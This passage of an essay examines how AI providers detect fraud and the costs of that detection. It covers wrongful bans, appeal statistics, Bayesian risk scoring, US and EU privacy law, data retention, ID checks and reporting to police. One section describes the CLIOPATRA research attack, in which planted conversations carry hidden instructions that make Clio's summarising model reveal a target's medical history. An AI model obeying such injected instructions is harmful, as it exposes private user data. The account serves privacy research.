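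Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) reports a central bank figure of about 10,000 flagged accounts a week in September 2025. Some surely belonged to real money mules, but the figure doesn't show how many. The freezes also affected people who never lost access to an account. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusually high cash withdrawals to fear of the freezes. Many merchants also began taking more payments in cash. Cash is harder to trace, so the crackdown may have made some crimes harder to detect.

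Thai banks responded by reducing the harm to customers flagged by mistake. Under the new guidelines described in Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025), a bank would hold only the sum linked to fraud, leave the rest of the account open, and notify the customer by text message or in its app. Innocent customers would get their money back within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. This lowers A in the threshold rule, so a bank can reasonably act on weaker evidence. A model provider could similarly restrict one feature, such as bulk messaging through its API, and leave the user's other access unchanged.

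### Wrongful bans at AI companies

Anthropic publishes total bans, appeals and overturned bans every six months. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with those it published for late 2025. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
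| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or it became more willing to correct them, but we can't tell which from the totals.

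They don't give the share of bans that were wrong, either. If the only wrong bans were the ones Anthropic reversed on appeal, the share was 0.37% in early 2026. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, it was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The second figure is probably too high, because a scammer with many throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. But some honest users don't appeal either, and a company can reject a valid appeal.

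The totals also include accounts Anthropic banned for reasons other than fraud, such as being opened from an unsupported country, so they can't show how many of its users are scammers.

OpenAI publishes less usable information about its mistakes. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. EU law requires online services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. In its report for 2024, OpenAI responded that people usually review the violations that can lead to a ban, and that one of its moderation models had improved by 42% on an internal test, but readers can't tell from either statement how many bans were wrong.

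OpenAI publishes more detailed figures for the EU in separate data files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of people locked out.

Rejected appeals aren't reliable evidence that a ban was correct. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user wrote that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A support employee confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI restored a group of incorrectly suspended users within about three hours, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Nothing links either incident to fraud detection.

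One mistake can affect many people when a provider treats linked accounts as a group. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine fintech company. NDTV reports that Anthropic cited policy violations without saying which terms Belo had broken. Staff who relied on Claude for daily work lost their saved conversations and connections to other software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo got its access back after 15 hours and that the suspension was apparently a false positive. By then, the company's complaint had spread widely online. Other users said they had been filling in the same appeal form for months without success.

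A wrongful ban does more harm when the account is also used for other things. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer who lost his Google account in November while trying to complete an ID check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Google said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It compared these systems to a bank's monitoring. The developer got his account back within a day, after millions of people saw his post and a Google DeepMind employee promised to help.

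Google said that it normally responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity with a warning, then disables only that service. This makes sense under the threshold rule, because losing an AI tool harms a user far less than losing email, photos and the ability to reset other passwords. Google also promised to let more people recover a suspended account with a code sent by text message. That would help a user whose account looked hijacked, but not one whom Google suspected of running a scam, because a scammer could also receive the code.

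The case may also have changed how honest people behave. Some developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts, and others recommended opening a spare Google account before trying it. New accounts with no history are a common sign of fraud. If enough honest users open them out of fear, a new account becomes weaker evidence of fraud, and those users become more likely to be flagged.

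### Honest users who resemble scammers

Providers don't publish false positives by type of user, so nobody can say for certain who suffers most from them. But the published scam cases suggest which honest users are most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

People who write in a second language risk being flagged because they use AI models for the same tasks as scam compounds. A migrant whose landlord, employer and partner speak three different languages may translate both sides of a conversation every day, which most native speakers rarely need to do. Bulk marketers are also at risk because they need lists of likely payers, as are fraud researchers because they need realistic examples of scams.

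A user's location can also count against them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam networks it had banned probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. But OpenAI also offers ChatGPT in Myanmar, so a user there may be a student or a shop owner. Suppose that 5% of a provider's 10,000 fraudsters are in Myanmar, but only 0.1% of its honest users (both shares are invented). Being in Myanmar then has a likelihood ratio of 50. The provider would still have about 100,000 honest users there and only 500 fraudsters, so a user in Myanmar would have a 99.5% chance of being honest.

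Location could be useful in combination with other evidence, but using it spreads mistakes unevenly across countries. If an ordinary flag has a likelihood ratio of 78 and is independent of location, a flagged account in Myanmar has about a 28% probability of fraud, compared with 0.8% for flagged accounts overall. A provider that required ID checks when the probability of fraud reached 5% would ask every flagged user in Myanmar for ID, including the 72% who were honest, but would not ask an honest user in France who behaved the same way.

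Complaints from Russian users of Claude show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a provider treats a group differently. Tech Times UK reports that, besides the subscriber in New Zealand, people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia said they lost their accounts after an identity check. One user shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had confirmed the findings. The message didn't describe the signals, so the user had nothing specific to dispute.

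A provider could check for such differences by comparing how often it overturns bans in different countries and languages. It would also have to review a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed, because people who struggle with the appeal form's language may be less likely to use it.

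## What does monitoring accounts cost in privacy?

Monitoring accounts invades privacy more than filtering messages does, because a provider has to keep and compare months of conversation. Those conversations are often more personal than anything in a bank's records. Software can do most of the reading, and a provider can delete most of the text early. But staff still have to open some accounts, and many of those will belong to honest users. US law gives bank customers very little protection from this kind of surveillance. It will probably protect conversations with AI models better, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

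### Payments and conversations

When a woman pays $150 to a clinic, her bank records the amount, the date and the clinic's name. If she asks a chatbot about the same visit, she may type in her symptoms and test results, and mention that she hasn't told her husband.

| Event | What the bank's record shows | What a conversation with a model might show |
|---|---|---|
| A visit to a clinic | $150 to the clinic | Symptoms, test results, who else knows |
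| A divorce | $3,000 to a law firm | Why the marriage failed, plans for the children |
| A new relationship | Two restaurant bills | Private messages, doubts about the partner |
| The retired teacher's payment | $6,000 to the shopkeeper | Weeks of her replies, pasted in by the scammer |

Payment records are also revealing when someone reads enough of them. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in 1974 that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", because they show his doctors, political allies and religion. A bank may also see nearly everything a customer buys, while some people use a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets. But conversations can reveal more than payments because they contain people's reasons and plans. They are also easier to misread, since a novelist's notes for a chapter about a con man can look like preparation for a real con.

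The teacher never used the chatbot or agreed to the provider's terms, but her messages are in the provider's records because the scammer put them there. Honest users also paste in messages from friends, patients and employees, so monitoring an account exposes people who have no account themselves.

Monitoring an account requires keeping its message history, whereas a content filter can check a message in a second and then discard it. In OpenAI's romance-baiting case, the chats moved from golf to affection and then to trading apps, and a provider that deleted each message after a day would never see that sequence. Linking accounts requires still more data, such as data about the devices and payment cards behind them.

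The US Supreme Court observed in a 2014 case about searching phones that different kinds of information "reveal much more in combination than any isolated record" (quoted in Solove, 2026, *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*). A provider that combines an account's messages to find scammers likewise exposes more about honest users than any single message would.

### How US law came to allow bank surveillance

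The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report some of them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), ruling that making a bank keep records was not a search because the government still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see them. The Court also let the government require reports of large cash transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting could raise serious constitutional questions, and Justice Douglas dissented.

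Two years later, the Court decided *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had used subpoenas, without a warrant, to get Mitch Miller's records from two banks. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan summarized *Miller* as holding that a depositor has no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips, because he voluntarily gave them to the bank and its employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

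Congress restored some protection in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act. Under the act, a federal agency that wants a customer's bank records usually has to notify the customer, who can object in court. But the act exempts the reports that banks must file, including SARs. The innocent shopkeeper whose bank files a SAR will probably never know there was anything to challenge, whereas someone whose house the police search usually finds out and can challenge the search if prosecutors use what it turned up.

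FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of these reports by officials in fiscal 2025, or about 175,000 a day, though an investigator may look up the same name several times. Anthony argues that each of these searches should have required a warrant. He also recounts a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI had found the database a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address, and he compares this to using a phone book.

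The government relies on *Miller* to argue that police don't need a warrant because customers have no protected interest in the records. It also argues that investigators often search before they have enough evidence to get a warrant. The Congressional Research Service notes that tracing money, partly with FinCEN's data, has reportedly contributed to a substantial number of money-laundering convictions. It doesn't estimate how many of those convictions would have been possible with warrants.

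A warrant requirement might protect people more through the work it creates than through judges' decisions. The law professor Daniel Solove cites a study on his TeachPrivacy blog (2026) in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review one. Reviewing 63.9 million searches at that speed would take about 3.2 million hours. Police would have to give up most of the searches, including nearly all the idle or speculative ones, but also some that would have led to the shopkeeper's other accounts.

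### Whether the same reasoning covers AI conversations

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a provider can monitor its own service within its terms and any privacy statutes that apply. A constitutional question arises when police demand users' conversations or a law forces the provider to hand them over.

*Chatrie* is the most relevant recent Supreme Court ruling. Police investigating a credit union robbery obtained Google's location data for phones that had been nearby. The Court held, six to three, that this was a search, even though users had let Google collect the data. Justice Kagan distinguished phone location data from bank records because it reveals much more and because people don't really choose to share it. She compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

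A conversation with a chatbot looks much more like an email than a deposit slip. But *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, by the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), points out that *Chatrie* is about location, so it doesn't settle the matter by itself. The paper proposes combining it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider.

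Prosecutors could plausibly reply that a chatbot user, unlike someone sending an email, is writing to the company's own product, which has to process the words to answer them. That is closer to Miller handing his checks to the bank. In *United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud case, the government argued that chatbot exchanges carry no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, but that argument was about attorney-client privilege, not whether police need a warrant. The government already had a warrant for the defendant's ChatGPT records, and in June 2026 the judge refused to cancel it. In another case, a judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged.

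Monitoring could weaken users' legal protection. The *Warshak* court suggested that people might lose their expectation of privacy if their email provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor their messages. A prosecutor could quote an AI provider's description of its fraud monitoring to make the same argument. *Chatrie* helps users because the Court refused to treat the ordinary use of a phone service as consent to share data with the government.

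Lower courts disagree about related kinds of data. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025, before *Chatrie*, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to the lawyer Fallon. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court had found a privacy interest in search history under the state's constitution.

The type of demand also matters. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that the known warrants for AI conversations each named a suspect. Police could instead ask a provider to identify everyone who made a certain request. If police looking for romance scammers asked for every user who requested an affectionate Spanish translation, nearly all the names would belong to innocent people. A federal appeals court has held that location warrants covering everyone in an area are unconstitutional for a similar reason, but the Supreme Court left that issue open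 in *Chatrie*.

A law that copied the Bank Secrecy Act for AI companies would therefore have a weak legal foundation, because it would rely on *Miller*, which the Court has now twice refused to extend to phone location data. TeachPrivacy points out that bank accounts were just as indispensable as phones, so the new reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Miller* even for banks. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie*, doubted that Americans expect no privacy in their bank records. The Court has not overruled *Miller*, however, and police can still use it.

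If the government required providers to search conversations for fraud, courts might treat the providers as its agents and apply the Fourth Amendment to their monitoring. US child-protection law avoids this problem by requiring online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to look for it. A fraud law could make the same distinction, but it would give providers a reason not to look for fraud, since they would have to report what they found.

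EU law regulates the company's monitoring directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a provider to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Preventing fraud can be one, but it covers only the processing necessary for that purpose. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or sex life. A provider would find it hard to argue that it needs to process everyone's medical questions to catch people who forge lawyers' bar cards.

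The GDPR also gives users more ways to challenge a decision than US bank customers have. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. If a provider's software banned a user in Vienna for fraud, that user could make a similar claim. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim, because the court ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision when people rely on it heavily.

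### Letting software read first

A provider can expose fewer users' conversations to staff by having software narrow the list of flagged accounts before anyone reads them. If staff at the provider with 100 million accounts opened every flagged account, they would read the conversations of 4,400 fraudsters and about 566,000 honest users.

Suppose a second automated review clears 95% of the honest users and, by mistake, 10% of the fraudsters (both rates are invented). Staff would then open 32,260 accounts, 28,300 from honest users and 3,960 from fraudsters. The provider would miss 440 more fraudsters, but staff would read the chats of about 538,000 fewer honest users. Staff could also start with the messages that caused the flag and open the rest of the account only if those looked suspicious.

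The automated check alone exposes little, because the provider's software already processes every message to answer it. But people who know about the monitoring may stop asking a chatbot about an illness or a debt, even if no employee would have read the question.

### Anthropic's Clio

Another way to limit reading is to look for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this. It works in five steps:

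1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. The system converts the descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and gives the group a title and a summary, again without private details.
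4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. The system sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map.

An analyst sees a heading such as "debugging code" and how common that topic is, but not who asked or what they wrote. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. They found no private information in the final summaries produced from 5,000 real conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

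Clio also found abuse that nobody could have seen in a single chat. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and banned them. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these schemes because the wording varied.

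But Anthropic removes much of the privacy protection when it uses Clio to catch abusers. It keeps groups that come from only a few accounts, skips the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results back to individual accounts. It has to do this because it can only ban specific accounts. Anthropic promises on its privacy site that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyzes an individual, but this promise covers only the research use, and in safety work Clio's results determine whose conversations people will read.

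This still exposes fewer people than reading chats at random. Anthropic also says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, so a person has to examine an account before Anthropic bans it.

Clio would probably be better at finding a scam group's automated accounts than a single careful scammer. It can't establish what a user intends, and it would probably group a scammer's affectionate translations with those of honest couples. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers, and found that these often missed sexual content when the user had asked only for a translation. The classifiers also flagged harmless requests, including résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

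Even the research version may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. They assumed that the attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker writes fake conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to the models. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49. If the target's conversation joins them, the group is large enough to be kept, and the hidden instructions tell the summarizing model to reveal what the real patient said.

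The attack revealed the medical history in up to 65% of the target conversations, and when the attacker identified a disease, the answer was almost always right. The targets were artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public collection. The attack worked on fewer targets when Clio analyzed more conversations at once. An attacker would also need to see the summaries and get their fake chats into the sample.

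Anthropic questioned how practical the attack was but acknowledged the general risk and is exploring better filters. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and later published the summaries. The auditors it hired for that project could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an attacker who plants conversations. They argue for systems with a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had found such limits hard to apply to written summaries.

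### How long companies keep conversations

US banks generally have to keep Bank Secrecy Act records for five years. Model providers set most of their own retention periods. The table lists the periods in their consumer policies as of late 2025.

| Company | Ordinary conversations | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged for a violation, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |
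| OpenAI | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Longer where security or the law requires it |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, which the user can change | Up to 3 years for conversations that human reviewers have seen |

Under Anthropic's policy, if a classifier wrongly flags an honest user's chat, the company may keep the chat even after the user deletes it. Otherwise, a scammer could erase the evidence. Anthropic could reduce the harm to honest users by returning a chat to the normal retention schedule once a reviewer has cleared it.

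A provider could also keep a score and delete the text. Bayes' rule for an account needs only a running total:

log odds after a message = log odds before it + log of the message's likelihood ratio

In the earlier example, each request for a warmer tone had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and every other message had a ratio of 0.875. Each request for a warmer tone adds about 0.41 to the account's total, and every other message subtracts about 0.13. After a hundred messages, the provider would hold one number per account and none of the conversations.

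The drawback of keeping only a score is that nobody can check it. Without the messages, a reviewer couldn't look for a forged bar card, and a banned novelist couldn't show that the system had misread a chapter. The score is also information about a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that whether coded data count as personal depends on whether the holder can identify the person behind them, and a provider can match a score to its account. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary messages soon after scoring them and keep only the few that changed the score most.

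A court order can override a retention limit. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The order affected people who had no part in the dispute, such as a user who had deleted a conversation about a divorce. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the court later scaled the order back, but that the parties could still demand the logs OpenAI had already saved.

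### Identity documents held by another company

Identity checks create a separate collection of sensitive data. Persona stores the IDs and selfies it collects for Anthropic. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps the images, but its help page does not give the period. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. SC Media reports that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, and that users have criticized Persona's retention policies.

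This arrangement separates the passport from the conversations, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems would not find the images there. But hackers also target outside firms. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers had compromised one of its customer-service contractors and might have obtained photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A few months earlier, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date, had exposed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had submitted for verification.

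Victims of such a breach can't change their faces the way they could change a password. Scammers could also use the stolen images to pass identity checks elsewhere. A provider that only needs to recognize banned users could limit the damage by deleting the images after the check and keeping a coded version of the document number, but it would then have less evidence to show a user who disputed a match.

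### Reporting users to the authorities

Unlike banks, model providers mostly decide for themselves whether to report a user. That discretion became a political issue in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had banned the shooter's account without telling the police.

Canada's federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). One safety advocate said its effect would depend on details still to come. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted the law in place quickly but said it fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma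 says* (2026).

Pressure grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. It was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). C-34 was still a proposal at the end of September. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI should have alerted police to warning signs in a user's chats, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026).

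None of this would clearly require a provider to report a romance scam. The EU's existing duty is also about violence. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that host users' content must tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

Lawmakers have good reasons to treat violence differently. People can die if a warning is missed, which justifies reporting on weaker evidence. But that evidence is often only what someone typed, which may be fiction or an expression of anger. A mistaken report could send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller, or who had confided in a chatbot because they were afraid to talk to anyone else.

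Fraud leaves facts that others can check more often than violence does. A bank can look up the shopkeeper's account number, and a bar association can confirm that a lawyer doesn't exist. The provider can also usually wait a day for a reviewer to look at the case, unless a victim is about to pay. Applying the low threshold used in violence cases would expose many honest users for little benefit, especially if the threat of fines led providers to over-report as banks do.

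A fraud report can also reveal much less of the conversation. The provider could send police the forged bar card, the account number and the name of the fake law firm, and withhold the months of messages around them. If the police wanted the rest, they could use the report to ask a judge for a warrant. The law forbids a bank to tell a customer about a report, but an AI provider could tell the user once the investigation was over, which would give an innocent user a chance to correct it.
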